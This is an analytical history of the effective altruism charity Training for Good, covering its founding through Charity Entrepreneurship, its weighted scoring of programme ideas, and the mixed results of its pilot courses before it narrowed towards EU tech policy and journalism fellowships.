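# Training for Good: how a general skills charity was founded and turned towards AI policy

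## Why did Charity Entrepreneurship want a training charity, and who founded it?

Training for Good was a charity that taught professional skills to people who wanted to do good with their careers. Cillian Crosson, Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson founded it in 2021, and for about a year it ran short courses on subjects ranging from salary negotiation to grantmaking. It then closed almost all of them, but kept a fellowship that placed graduates in European technology policy and added another for early-career journalists.

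The two fellowships have since become separate organisations. Talos Network (2024), which runs the policy fellowship, describes itself as "formerly Training for Good". Tarbell, the journalism organisation, operates legally as "Training for Good" through an American fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money on behalf of smaller groups. The policy fellowship is still running, and the Future of Life Institute's July grant notice, *Talos Network* (2026), lists $129,000 for it.

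### Effective altruism, meta charities and the incubator

Training for Good came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and time, and to act on the answer. Many of the charities its members favour help people or animals directly, for example by providing malaria nets or campaigning against cages for hens. A meta charity helps indirectly, by training people, raising funds or founding other charities. This can multiply the effect of a donation. If a fundraising group spends one dollar and so moves five dollars to malaria nets that donors would otherwise have spent on themselves, it has done five times as much good as a direct gift of the same dollar. But it is hard to know what would have happened without the meta charity, and harder still when there are more steps between its work and the people or animals it aims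 to help.

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) is itself a meta charity, a London organisation that produces new charities. It has since renamed itself Ambitious Impact and kept the old name for its incubation programme. CE's researchers choose the ideas first, whereas usually a founder has an idea and then looks for money. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *November 2020* (2020) grant report, CE then recruits people to carry out the ideas and gives them training, mentoring and seed funding. The training lasts two months, and participants leave with a co-founder. The fund, which pays for projects that support the movement, gave CE $300,000 in that round.

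In its first years, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) worked mostly on global health and animal welfare. CE's *What Areas Are the Most Promising to Start New EA Meta Charities* explains that it wanted to confirm its model worked in areas where results are easier to measure before trying areas where they are harder to measure. After two formal programmes, CE felt confident enough to try them.

CE's thinking is set out most fully in *Why EA meta, and the top 3 charity ideas in the space*, a forum post of 6 January 2021 by Joey Savoie, a co-founder of CE, and Vaidehi Agarwalla. They gave several reasons for acting then. CE's staff had founded or advised half a dozen meta charities. 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known careers adviser, had said publicly what it would and would not cover, which left gaps for others. They had also been impressed by one of CE's own charities, Animal Advocacy Careers,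 which advises people who want to work for animals. It had pre-registered a study of its advice calls, publishing its plan for testing them in advance.

These arguments are mostly about CE's readiness and less about whether the movement needed a training charity. The claim of readiness also relies on CE's own view of its record. When CE's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing* later reported how its first 23 charities were doing, one reader replied that the success rates looked "implausibly good" and favoured a comprehensive evaluation by an outside organisation.

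### What about 40 people told CE

To find ideas, CE interviewed about 40 people in the movement for an average of an hour each. They were eight current or former leaders of local groups and staff from 16 organisations. CE looked for people who had spent considerable time on meta questions, which is a sensible way to get informed answers. But the people a training charity would train, who were still looking for useful work, were represented mainly by the group leaders.

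Charity Entrepreneurship asked whether a new charity should concentrate on money, ideas or talent. Money got 34%, ideas 26% and talent 23%, and the other 17% were unsure or thought all three were equally well covered. But the average question drew only about 35 answers, and at that size the gap between money and talent is roughly four people, so the reasons are more useful than the ranking. People who chose money thought it could buy the other two, while those who chose talent said there was little to do for anyone who missed out on the top jobs. Many interviewees also thought, however, that new careers and mentoring groups had already made talent far less neglected.

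CE also sorted ideas from the movement's online forum into nine categories and asked interviewees to rate each category. The search for new causes scored 3.58 out of 5, outreach to particular groups 3.38 and better written material 2.86. Training fell under "community member improvement", which came fourth with 2.75, though the bottom six categories all scored between 2.61 and 2.75. The category also included loans, book clubs and religious subgroups, so its score doesn't reflect views on training alone. CE summarised training itself as "quite hit and miss in people's minds".

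Interviewees did want more people with research and communication skills, but they disliked the idea of people in the movement teaching each other things that are already taught well elsewhere. This was a version of the complaint CE heard most often, that people in the movement work out management training or financial advice by trial and error when they could ask someone who knows.

A serious objection to a training charity is that universities and commercial trainers already sell courses in writing, management and fundraising, and a handful of newcomers would not obviously teach those subjects better. A small charity could more plausibly provide what a course catalogue leaves out, by telling people which skill is worth their time, holding them to a deadline, and finding someone experienced to criticise their work.

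### The "EA training" idea

CE still recommended a training charity. It had described the interviews as one piece of data among others, and its researchers went on to write shallow reports on about ten ideas and deeper ones on the best. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Top EA Meta Charity Ideas for the 2021 Incubation Program* promised only about five pages for each of the deeper reports. Some of the other interview answers also leaned towards training. More interviewees wanted to improve the people already in the movement (42%) than to expand it (35%), and the shortage of ways to get involved came up at least ten times. Savoie and Agarwalla do not explain how training came out ahead of written material, the better-liked category.

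Charity Entrepreneurship argued that the most important talent gaps often change faster than people can retrain, and faster than mass outreach can bring in outsiders who already have the skill. Someone who spends three years preparing to fill this year's gap may find it closed by the time they are ready. A charity that taught only one skill would have the same problem, so Charity Entrepreneurship proposed one that would not specialise. It would survey the movement once or twice a year to find the current skill bottleneck, a shortage of people with a particular skill that holds back work for which money is available. It would then run a course on that skill and change the subject for the next round. One round might cover operations, and the next communications or how to avoid burnout.

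Savoie and Agarwalla expected two to four rounds a year, each lasting perhaps a few weeks. About half of the material would come from existing sources, which partly answers the complaint about redoing existing work, and much of the staff's work would be gathering resources and mentors. They wanted founders who had worked in generalist jobs or taught, and who could quickly sort through many books and courses on an unfamiliar topic.

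The design has a drawback that they do not discuss. A charity that changes its subject every few months is always teaching something for the first time, and never has enough participants in any one course to learn much about whether it works. The plan also assumes that a few weeks of training can close an important skill gap. That seems plausible for salary negotiation, but much less so for running a large research team, which mostly requires years of similar experience.

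CE had reported that job-seekers were frustrated because they saw only a few worthwhile openings. A commenter on the forum copy of *What Areas Are the Most Promising to Start New EA Meta Charities* doubted that useful roles were scarce. The commenter thought that people struggled to work out which path suited them, and that the movement was concentrated in too few kinds of work. One neglected area they mentioned was EU policy, where they knew of very few people from the movement. If the commenter was right, a course in a scarce skill would help less than a way into an unfamiliar institution, which is closer to what Training for Good ended up providing.

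### CE's doubts about meta charities

Savoie and Agarwalla acknowledged first that a meta charity might encourage people to do more meta work, who would then encourage others to do the same, leaving nobody to do the direct work that was supposed to justify it. They thought this especially likely for charities that set out to improve the EA community, as a training charity for its members would.

They also worried about measuring impact, which is hard when a programme is several steps removed from its final result, feedback takes years, and many other things influence the outcome. Charities then rely on proxies, and a badly chosen proxy becomes a vanity metric, a number that looks good but does not track what matters. They gave the example of an adviser who asks clients whether they liked the session, when a client may have loved it and changed nothing. They noted that even 80,000 Hours had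 replaced its entire evaluation system in 2019 after hearing back from people it had advised in earlier years.

Training is vulnerable to all of this. For a course to do good, a participant has to learn something, use it to get or improve a job, and achieve more in that job than whoever would have held it instead. That last comparison is the counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it. A feedback form at the end of a course can't measure this.

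CE's answer was partly a set of rules. A new meta charity should have a clear theory of change, meaning the steps that lead from its programme to the result it wants. It should keep those steps few, measure the direct impact at the end of them, and publish careful estimates while it was still building a track record. CE also relied on trust in its founders. Savoie and Agarwalla thought that people often hold meta charities to too low a standard, but said that experience had made them confident that CE's founders would hold themselves to a high one. They cited Animal Advocacy Careers, which is decent evidence about one charity. But they proposed no outside check in case later founders were less strict with themselves, so a great deal depended on who those founders were.

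### The 2021 programme and the three founders

The programme ran from 28 June to 27 August 2021. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting* (2021) reports more than 2,000 applications and 27 graduates from 16 countries. A later fundraising page for the Tarbell Fellowship gives the number of candidates as about 3,000, but CE's figure is probably better because it dates from 2021. Some graduates did not start charities and instead took jobs at existing organisations, joined regional research groups or set up a grantmaking foundation.

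Five charities came out of it, with $537,000 in grants between them. Training for Good got $175,000, the largest grant and almost a third of the total. High Impact Professionals, which helps people in ordinary jobs do more good and closely resembles another of CE's three meta ideas, got $100,000. The Shrimp Welfare Project and Healthier Hens also got $100,000 each, and a group campaigning for alcohol taxes got $62,000. The third meta idea, a charity to search for new causes, did not start until 2022, also with $100,000, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*. CE did not explain in its announcement why training received so much more. The number of founders cannot be the whole reason, because Healthier Hens also had three.

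For the 2021 grants as a whole, CE thanked the foundation Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and its own seed network, a group of professionals who back new charities. Training for Good wrote in its launch post that its $175,000 came from the seed network.

The same post describes the founders, who met on the programme. Thompson, the experienced trainer of the three, had co-founded the Entrepreneurs Academy in Ireland, where he was head of learning, and had spent more than ten years designing and running leadership courses for companies. He was the only founder who worked half time. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good*, a profile of the charity, lists him as head of training and the other two as directors.

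Crosson had studied mathematics and English literature at Trinity College Dublin. By his own count, he had five years of experience delivering training, including two as a primary school teacher and one as training officer of NiteLine Dublin, a student mental health organisation. He had also led introductory discussion groups on effective altruism. Van Putten had worked as a management consultant, founded several non-profits and social enterprises in education, and directed EA Netherlands, the movement's Dutch branch. He had also helped launch a ten-month programme on better decision-making at the Dutch foreign ministry.

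This was a good match for the generalists and teachers CE had asked for. None of the three listed any work on AI, and their closest experience to government policy was van Putten's project at the ministry. Van Putten had a small piece of evidence that short programmes can change what people do. In a comment under the launch post, he described workshops he had organised at EA Netherlands for people aged about 35 on average. Three of the 25 participants made considerable changes, such as pledging large sums or moving to higher-impact jobs. He added that there had been no control group, and the participants had already shown an interest in doing good, so some of the three might have changed anyway.

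Accounts of when the charity started differ by a few weeks. The EA Forum's index page, *Training for Good*, dates the launch post to 6 October 2021, while an update that Training for Good published in November 2022 puts the launch in September. Both could be right, since the incubation programme ended in the last days of August and the founders may well have spent September working on the four pilot courses they announced in October.

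## What did it set out to do, and how did it choose its first programmes?

In October 2021, Crosson, van Putten and Thompson announced a very broad mission for Training for Good. It would train people "to tackle the most pressing global problems", whichever those turned out to be. The founders thought the movement was failing to make use of people who wanted to help, and that it also lacked people with certain important skills.

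### Low talent utilisation

Talent utilisation is the share of willing and able people in the movement who have found useful work to do. The founders thought it was low but gave no figure. They cited survey data showing more than 6,000 committed members, most of whom wanted high-impact careers, and argued that people who find nothing concrete to do tend to lose interest and leave. This also makes recruiting less valuable, because new members face the same shortage of useful work.

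The figure of 6,000 is probably too high. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), published by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, its founder Benjamin Todd cites an estimate of 6,500 "active" members from the 2019 survey, but only about 2,300 of them were highly engaged.

### Skill bottlenecks and the funding overhang

The founders took their argument about scarce skills from the same article by Todd. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, and that this money had grown faster than the number of people able to spend it well. He called the excess a funding overhang.

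Todd illustrated this with admittedly half-invented numbers. If the movement has $50 billion and 7,500 people, and its donors employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, salaries cost $225 million a year. If the donors can spend 2% of their capital each year without running it down, they have $1,000 million to spend and $775 million left after salaries. The same calculation for 2015 left $125 million. Todd pointed out that the surplus would not go to waste, since donors could invest it or hire people outside the movement. But he thought they would still miss some of the best opportunities because they lacked people who could devise large projects, run them, or evaluate grants.

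Training for Good described the $46 billion as money for meta causes and longtermist ones, which aim to protect future generations. But Todd's total covered the whole movement, including global health, where he thought an overhang was less obvious. He also warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion.

More than a third of the effective altruism movement's money, $16.5 billion, belonged to the team behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (2022) puts the peak at close to $50 billion in mid-2022, when Forbes valued the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, at $24 billion. FTX collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new longtermist commitments, partly because its own capital had also shrunk. Two months later it set a new standard that only 40–70% of its longtermist spending over the previous 18 months would have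 met. 80,000 Hours (2023) then removed founding new projects from its top recommended careers, partly because funding had changed. With money scarce again, there was much less reason to train people to spend it.

In 2021, about 80% of the movement's members were under 35, and many were still choosing a career. But Todd wanted people whom a donor would trust with millions of dollars or a large team, and he warned that this trust was hard to earn.

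### The method and the four pilots

The founders planned to find the most pressing skill gaps through interviews, surveys, data and trial programmes. They would then design a course for each gap, using existing material where possible, and teach it, usually online, with techniques such as spaced repetition, in which students return to the same material at intervals. This plan was close to CE's original idea. But the founders chose their pilots before they had done much of this research. They called their understanding of the bottlenecks "somewhat limited", and when they announced a civil service course they were still surveying policymakers to learn "what (if any) trainable skill gaps exist".

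Michelle Hutchinson, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, had already questioned whether courses were the right format. In *Training bottlenecks in EA*, prompted by CE's interest in a training charity, she argued that people improve most when someone good at the work gives them a lot of feedback on it. She favoured a mentoring scheme that matched people carefully, though she admitted that her job might bias her towards anything resembling coaching. The founders' best evidence for courses came from Animal Advocacy Careers, whose studies weakly suggested that an online course did slightly more per dollar than advice calls, although the calls did slightly more for each participant. The founders also mentioned popular programmes by the philosopher Peter Singer and others, but popularity only shows that people want courses.

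They had three theories of change, and chose pilots to try out each of them:

- **Help under-used members into high-impact jobs.** In January 2022 a civil service course would help students and recent graduates compare government careers, and perhaps prepare them for interviews. Around July a grantmaking course would teach people to judge which projects a foundation should fund. The founders hoped that some of them would join foundations outside the movement and spread its ideas there.
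- **Bring in experienced professionals.** Around May a week-long retreat would introduce executives with at least ten years' experience to effective altruism and to senior staff at its organisations, which were short of managers.
- **Help people in valuable positions do more.** A one-day course, with up to four coaching sessions afterwards, would teach salary negotiation to people who were earning to give, meaning that they chose or kept a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The first trial was on 16 October, ten days after the launch post.

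The founders expected the negotiation course to produce an extra $20,000 to $22,000 in donations. That is about an eighth of their $175,000 seed grant, so the course would be worthwhile only if they also learned a lot from it.

Training for Good believed that organisations do best with a narrow focus, but said openly that it did not yet know where to focus. It therefore used its first year to explore, putting learning ahead of direct impact. It estimated a roughly 65% chance that it would drop at least one of its four pilots.

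None of the pilots was about AI. The founders were unsure which of the movement's competing worldviews was right, for instance on how much animals or future generations matter, and they expected diminishing returns from putting all their effort behind one. Training let them support several at once, since a negotiation course is as useful to someone who donates to malaria charities as to someone who donates to animal charities. It also let them change direction if a neglected cause turned out to be important. But it made the results hard to compare, because whether $20,000 in donations is better than a graduate's first job in a ministry depends on what the money would buy and what the graduate would work on.

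### How the founders scored their ideas

The founders listed more than 40 possible programmes, drawn from CE's suggestions, forum posts and their own brainstorming. They ranked these with a weighted factor model, marking each idea on several criteria, multiplying each mark by the weight of its criterion and adding up the results. They then roughly estimated the expected impact of the top ten and chose four.

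The seven weights the founders published add up to 105%. Rounding can't explain this, because rounding seven numbers to the nearest whole per cent changes their total by at most 3.5 points, so at least one weight is probably a mistake. Dividing each weight by 1.05 makes the total 100% without changing the ranking of programmes, but it can't recover the weights the founders meant to publish.

The table applies the weights to two invented programmes, a short course in interview skills and a long one for future leaders of pandemic prevention research. Their marks out of ten are also invented.

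| Criterion | Published weight | Normalised weight | Interview skills (invented marks) | Research leaders (invented marks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainability: how likely the team is to teach it successfully | 27% | 25.7% | 8 | 4 |
| Ease of measuring the results | 17% | 16.2% | 8 | 4 |
| Fit with the founders' experience | 15% | 14.3% | 8 | 3 |
| Speed of feedback on whether it worked | 14% | 13.3% | 9 | 2 |
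| Confidence in the theory of change | 12% | 11.4% | 5 | 7 |
| Ease of finding suitable participants | 12% | 11.4% | 8 | 5 |
| Neglectedness: how little good training exists already | 8% | 7.6% | 3 | 8 |
| **Total or weighted score** | **105%** | **100%** | **7.4** | **4.4** |

The interview course wins easily because it does well on trainability, ease of measurement and fast feedback, which together carry 55% of the weight. It would still score 6.6 with zero for theory of change and neglectedness, while the research programme would score only 4.8 with full marks on both.

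The criteria do not include the size of the problem. The research programme would still score 4.4 even if it had a good chance of preventing a pandemic. The founders considered size only when they estimated the impact of their top ten ideas, after setting aside at least 30 for other reasons. The ideas they set aside could easily have included a programme with a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good.

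Favouring skills that are easy to teach and measure is defensible for a year of exploration, because founders would learn very little in that year if a course took five years to show results. But commercial trainers are also most likely to cover these skills already, and the founders gave neglectedness the smallest weight of all their criteria.

### The September 2022 test

The founders gave themselves until September 2022 to find the first signs of impact. They would compare participants with similar control groups and look for three things:

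- more trainees entering high-impact careers, or getting closer to them, for example by reaching final interviews;
- trainees significantly improving their career plans;
- people in valuable roles increasing their impact.

If they saw none of these, they would consider moving away from training or closing the charity.

Setting a public deadline was good, but the test was easy to pass. Any one of the three signs was enough, and only the negotiation course had a numerical target. A better career plan is also easy to report and may never lead to a better career. A grantmaking course that started in July would have had only about two months to show results.

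The founders also did not explain where the control groups would come from. The cleanest way would have been to select participants at random from the suitable applicants and follow those not chosen. Instead, they accepted people onto the negotiation course as applications arrived and favoured early ones. Early applicants may well be keener than late ones, and keen people might have negotiated a raise without help.

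### Objections from readers

A reader of the launch post asked whether there was any evidence that people over 30 would switch careers, and suggested that retreats for high-achieving school pupils might do more good. Crosson, who posts on the forum as Cillian_, replied that the founders had little data. He said they had chosen mid-career professionals because the movement had mostly neglected them, so a trial would teach the founders more, and because several programmes for teenagers already existed. He also thought a course for young entrepreneurs would take too long to show results.

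Van Putten offered his Dutch workshops as evidence. Another commenter noted that the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, had recently hired several people over 30 with no previous involvement. These cases show that people over 30 sometimes switch, but not how often a week's retreat would persuade an executive to do so. The reader had conceded, though, that teenagers could not fill a shortage of managers.

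Another question, which nobody in the thread answered, was why anyone should think grantmaking skill was scarce. Todd's article had argued that it was, on the grounds that one more good grantmaker could unlock millions of dollars. But even if the skill was scarce, a course might not be able to supply it. When Crosson spoke to about 20 grantmakers in early 2022, they broadly agreed with Ollie Rodriguez's argument in *Grantmaking is more like a skill than a path* that an excellent grantmaker must first be an excellent generalist in a specific field.

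*Impact Grantmaking*, Training for Good's plan for the course, set a goal of roughly five to nine grantmaking jobs among at most 20 participants within six months. It also listed reasons why the course might be a bad idea. One was that a graduate might look better than a stronger candidate who had not taken the course, and get the job instead. Another was "a bit of a gap" between finishing a course and working at a foundation. By November 2022 Training for Good was reporting "mixed results" on whether the course was needed.

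The argument has returned in AI safety, where money is again plentiful. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), the username of Luke Muehlhauser at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that plenty of bright young people wanted such work, and asked why funders could not hire them. Muehlhauser answered that his team hired some people straight from university, but needed more experienced managers before it could take on many more. That kind of experience is hard to get from an eight-week course, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* advises people to build their skills in other jobs first. Others still think a course can help. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes working on one for BlueDot,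 which teaches AI safety.

A third commenter warned the founders not to confuse high-impact jobs with jobs at EA organisations, which could not hire many more people in the medium term. 80,000 Hours estimated that its job board listed about 240 supporting roles a year in its top problem areas, while perhaps 1,000 members were early in their careers and looking for such work. With about four people for every job, training mostly affects who gets hired. The commenter thought training for the skills these organisations need might be easier to offer, but was also very keen on programmes to prepare many people for high-impact careers elsewhere. Of the four pilots, the civil service course came closest to this, since governments have far more jobs to fill and do not depend on the movement's donors for funding.

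## What did the first programmes achieve, and why were most of them closed?

Training for Good ran three of its four planned pilots and added several unplanned programmes. By the time it published an update on 15 November 2022, it had closed or given away all but one. The founders counted about seven programmes, six of them discontinued, while Charity Entrepreneurship counts six in nine months. The counts agree if the seventh is the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which survived. Neither seems to include the EA Training Board, a listings page that the charity also closed.

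| Programme | When | Format | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiating for Good | Late 2021; February–March 2022 | Online workshop, later with a practice session | About 25; 35 |
| Impactful Policy Careers | December 2021; March 2022 | Two days; four weeks | No figure given |
| Coaching | From February 2022 | Four one-hour sessions over three months | 20 |
| Impact Grantmaking | From late March 2022 | Six weeks, part-time | About 10 |
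| EA Training Board | From April 2022 | Web page listing other organisations' programmes | – |
| Red Team Challenge | May–June 2022 | One workshop, then four weeks of research in teams | 35, in 10 teams |
| Capacity Ventures | No date given | Three-day online bootcamp, then a project of one to six months | About 10 |

### Negotiating for Good

The founders had planned the salary negotiation course as a full day. By February 2022 it had become a three-hour online workshop, with a 90-minute practice session two weeks later. Participants spent an hour or two on worksheets before each session. In the workshop they built a case for a raise and presented it to other participants for criticism. They then planned the negotiation, from messaging their manager to making counter-offers, and rehearsed it in a five-minute role play. The course was free, but Training for Good asked everyone to pledge at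 least half of any raise to effective charities.

About 25 people took the first version in late 2021. The founders wrote in January 2022 that "quite a few" of them had already negotiated sizable raises, but didn't say how many people had done so or how large the raises were. One participant who was asked for a testimonial replied that it would be easier to write once they knew the outcome.

The founders reported a "net promoter score" of 4.8 out of 5 from 15 respondents in the first round and 9.1 out of 10 for the 35 people in the second. These are probably average ratings, because a real net promoter score runs from −100 to 100. It is the percentage of people who are very likely to recommend something minus the percentage who are unlikely to. The ratings show that people liked the course, which is the kind of evidence CE had warned could become a vanity metric.

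Participants' self-rated confidence in their negotiating skills rose noticeably, from 2.3 to 3 out of 5, though this only brought them to the middle of the scale. The rise is also weak evidence that they earned more, since someone can feel more confident and never ask for a raise, or ask and be refused.

The founders had expected $20,000 to $22,000 in extra donations. Participants pledged half of each raise, so $20,000 in donations would have required $40,000 in raises, or about $1,140 for each of the 35 people in the February round. This looks achievable for people in well-paid jobs, and some may have managed it. But the November update gives no total for raises or donations, which is disappointing because this pilot's results should have been the easiest of the four to count in dollars.

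By then the founders were unsure whether the course did any net good. It might have encouraged people to stay in jobs where they could donate relatively little, when they would have done more good by working directly on an important problem. It might also have discouraged people from moving to careers where they could donate far more, such as quantitative trading or founding a company.

Some invented numbers illustrate the second worry. Suppose a participant wins a raise of $4,000 and donates half of it. If the course also persuades someone to stay in their job when they would otherwise have become a trader and given an extra $50,000 a year, that cancels out 25 successful negotiations. The founders gave no examples of this, and four and a half hours of training seems unlikely to change someone's career often. But the expected benefit was also small, so even a rare mistake could outweigh it.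 A before-and-after survey of confidence would not reveal the problem, because the people who stayed in the wrong job might be the most satisfied.

### Impact Grantmaking

In the full version of the grantmaking course, Training for Good planned for participants to work at least ten hours a week for eight weeks, learning to investigate a problem quickly, map who else was funding it, and estimate the value of a grant. They would then recommend how to spend $50,000. The founders hoped this would fund opportunities that large donors had missed and give participants something to show an employer.

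They ran a trial version at about half the weekly hours. Crosson recruited for it in early 2022, looking for five to ten people with experience in a relevant field. It was due to last eight weeks but lasted six. Participants had no money to give away and could only write a report on what they would have funded.

The founders judged the pilot "largely unsuccessful". They suspected the main reason was that most participants had no access to grant money and so saw no real-world use for the course. This is believable, but if so, the trial left out the part that was supposed to make the programme work. Its failure is decent evidence against teaching grantmaking as an academic exercise, but much weaker evidence against the course the founders had designed. The update also doesn't say whether anyone got a grantmaking job, which was the goal.

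Another reason for closing the course was FTX's regranting programme, which gave many people outside the foundation a budget for making grants. In early 2022 Crosson had thought the course could complement the programme. By November the founders thought the programme had probably done more to diversify funding than their course could. FTX collapsed a few days before they published the update, so this reason no longer held, but they had dropped the course long before.

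### The Red Team Challenge

Red teaming means attacking an idea or plan to find its weaknesses. The founders took the format from a forum proposal for red-teaming fellowships, and offered $100 for the best suggestion of an idea to attack. Crosson's *Apply for Red Team Challenge* (2022) describes a workshop of two to three hours, after which teams of two to four people would spend four weeks criticising a claim influential in effective altruism. Each person was expected to put in about 16 hours. Experienced researchers would give feedback and pick a winner. The main aim was to let people test whether research suited them, and to leave them with something published.

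Training for Good's *Red Teaming Topics* gave teams topics ranging from deworming charities to wild animal suffering. One was the claim that people in the movement should pursue AI policy careers in the EU. The charity was brave to include it, having just announced a fellowship based on that claim.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) examined a forecast by Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy. He had put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Grilo and Holm fitted probability curves to the 2036 and 2100 figures from each of the three reports behind this forecast that gave their own numbers. They then combined the curves, giving more weight to the narrower ones.

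Grilo and Holm's curves gave 8–25% for 2036 and 18–80% for 2100, which fit Karnofsky's figures. For 2060 they gave only 11–42%, below his 50%. Grilo and Holm still found his forecast reasonable, partly because their curves were less reliable between the two fitted dates and partly because two of the three reports implied about 50% by 2060. Their weighting is open to question because it favoured narrow forecasts, which are confident but not necessarily accurate. It gave the most sceptical report just 5% of the weight.

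The critique had some small practical effects. After Grilo and Holm noted in an earlier version that one of Karnofsky's sources had not been reviewed, he added a note saying so. They also asked him to define transformative AI more clearly and explain how he had weighed his sources. A commenter, Peter Wildeford, pointed out that Grilo and Holm had swapped two figures in a table. The critique didn't overturn anything, but its effects were roughly what one would hope for from a first attempt at research.

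Anjay Friedman, Bryce Woodworth and Chris Lonsberry, another team from Training for Good's challenge, criticised a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney on whether anyone can predictably influence the far future. They worked on their critique from May through July instead of the planned four weeks.

Crosson had expected to repeat the challenge one to four times a year if the first round went well. The update says only that some of the ten teams published their critiques. It doesn't say whether any participants took research jobs or decided against them, which would also have been a useful result. The only reason the founders gave for ending the challenge was their decision to narrow the charity's scope.

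### Coaching, Capacity Ventures and the Training Board

Crosson and Thompson's *Apply for Professional Coaching* (2022) offered coaching sessions with Thompson, Daniel Kestenholz or Tee Barnett. Clients whose employers had a budget were expected to pay $175 a session, and others could pay what they could afford, down to nothing. One reader asked how this differed from applying to the coaches directly. Another suggested that the subsidy was one difference, and that a central scheme might also match clients to coaches better.

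The 20 people offered coaching included staff at Rethink Priorities, Founders Pledge and other well-known organisations in the movement. Training for Good had said it would measure the coaching's impact, but the update gives no results. The closest evidence comes from a separate trial that Barnett, one of Training for Good's coaches, ran with a dozen leaders between November 2021 and February 2022. The leaders estimated how much coaching had changed what they accomplished in the past month. Their median answer was 5%, the mean was about 13% and the highest was 75%. They were judging their own productivity for a coach they had worked with, so the median is better read as a sign that they found the coaching useful than as a measurement of its effect.

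Capacity Ventures was a bootcamp for aspiring founders, all of whom had reached the final stages of applying to CE's incubation programme. Afterwards, participants were to carry out a project of their own and make a plan to improve their weakest skills. The group was a sensible choice because CE had already found them promising and they had fairly similar ambitions. A comparison would also have been easier, since CE presumably had other finalists who didn't take the bootcamp. But Training for Good's founders didn't report a comparison or say what became of the projects.

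The Training Board listed courses, reading groups, grants, contests and fellowships run by others, much as 80,000 Hours lists jobs. A reader who later found a dead link was told in Training for Good's announcement thread that the charity had discontinued the board and recommended the EA Opportunities Board instead. There was little reason to maintain a second, similar board.

The board had been popular, though. Its announcement has 119 points from readers' votes on the EA Forum's index page for the charity, more than any of the charity's other posts except the launch. The announcement of the EU fellowship, which the founders came to value most, has 53. Readers may simply have preferred the board because it was a list that anyone could use at once.

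### Impactful Policy Careers

This programme grew out of the planned civil service course and has lasted longer than any other that Training for Good gave up. The first version, in December 2021, consisted of a career-planning workshop and a two-hour discussion with about ten Europeans who worked in policy, including a British civil servant and the founder of a think tank.

Training for Good drew four lessons from that discussion:

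- Advocacy groups struggle to find people who can write proposals that a government could actually enact, especially on animal welfare. People often learn this in a parliament, the civil service or a law degree, so going straight into advocacy may be a mistake.
- Party politics deserves more attention from people with the right characteristics, even though most who try it will fail.
- A civil servant can quickly become the government's expert on a subject that colleagues neglect, such as AI. Colleagues change departments often, so someone who stays put can gain influence beyond their rank.
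- People should look at the whole range of policy jobs before choosing one.

The advice is plausible, and the point about AI is relevant to what the charity did next. But ten people from one movement can't establish much about European government, and Training for Good itself warned readers not to change their minds too much based on this evidence.

After the four-week version in March 2022, the founders observed "several" moves into policy jobs, or into more influential ones. The people who moved gave the course a substantial share of the credit. This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, because others can check whether someone has a new job. It's still hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part, and because many people who sign up for a policy careers course are already looking for a policy job.

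Van Putten then handed the course to Moritz von Knebel, Thijs Jacobs and Jana Wilke, because Training for Good no longer had the capacity to run it. Jacobs and Wilke had taken the course themselves. Using its materials and a small grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, the three ran a new four-week round in late 2022. *What We've Learned from running an Impactful Policy Careers Workshop Series* (von Knebel, Jacobs and Wilke, 2023) gave far more detail than the founders had. The round had 85 applications and about 70 participants. Of the 27 who answered the final survey, 14 reported a short-term change in their career plans, which is about a fifth of everyone who started. The organisers noted an unusually high number of dropouts.

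The average number of jobs participants were considering applying for rose from 1.3 to 2.1. But the first figure came from the application form and the second from the survey, which mostly reached people who had attended all four workshops, so some of the rise may reflect who stayed. The organisers acknowledged this selection effect and their personal interest in the course's success. They planned to check participants' LinkedIn profiles about six months later, and in November 2024 a reader asked whether they had.

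The name next appeared at another CE charity, Animal Advocacy Careers. Its *Impactful Policy Careers Accelerator* (2024) invited people to a fully funded week in Brussels in March 2025 on careers in food and farming policy. In *What I learned from a week in the EU policy bubble*, Joris (2025) praised the organisers for choosing a neglected area where animal advocates could find useful jobs.

Another participant was less convinced. He guessed that in over 90% of jobs at the European Commission, someone who gave a tenth of their income to the Shrimp Welfare Project would do over 90% of their good through the donations. An organiser replied that hiring an animal advocate could change more at the Commission than at an animal charity, because the next-best candidate at the charity would also care about animals and the one at the Commission probably would not. The participant doubted that junior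 officials had enough freedom for this to matter. Much of the case for any policy careers course depends on how much freedom they have, which probably varies a lot between jobs.

By 2026 Impactful Policy Careers was operating under its own name, and its profile mentions no parent organisation. It now covers global health as well as animal welfare, and helps people prepare for the EU's competitive entry exams. It scheduled a Brussels week for 20 people from 27 September to 3 October 2026. The organisers say that more than half of the previous year's participants found policy roles within six months and were unlikely to have got them otherwise, but they offer no comparison to support the second claim. They choose graduates with strong language skills, many of whom might well have found a policy job anyway. It is also unclear how much of Training for Good's course survives beyond the name and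 the focus on Europe.

### The plan and the results

The retreat for experienced professionals, planned for around May 2022, seems never to have happened. Neither Training for Good nor CE lists it among the first year's programmes, and the forum's index page has no announcement of it. The founders' 65% forecast that they would drop at least one pilot therefore came true. The retreat was meant to test whether executives would leave their careers for jobs in the movement, and that question went unanswered.

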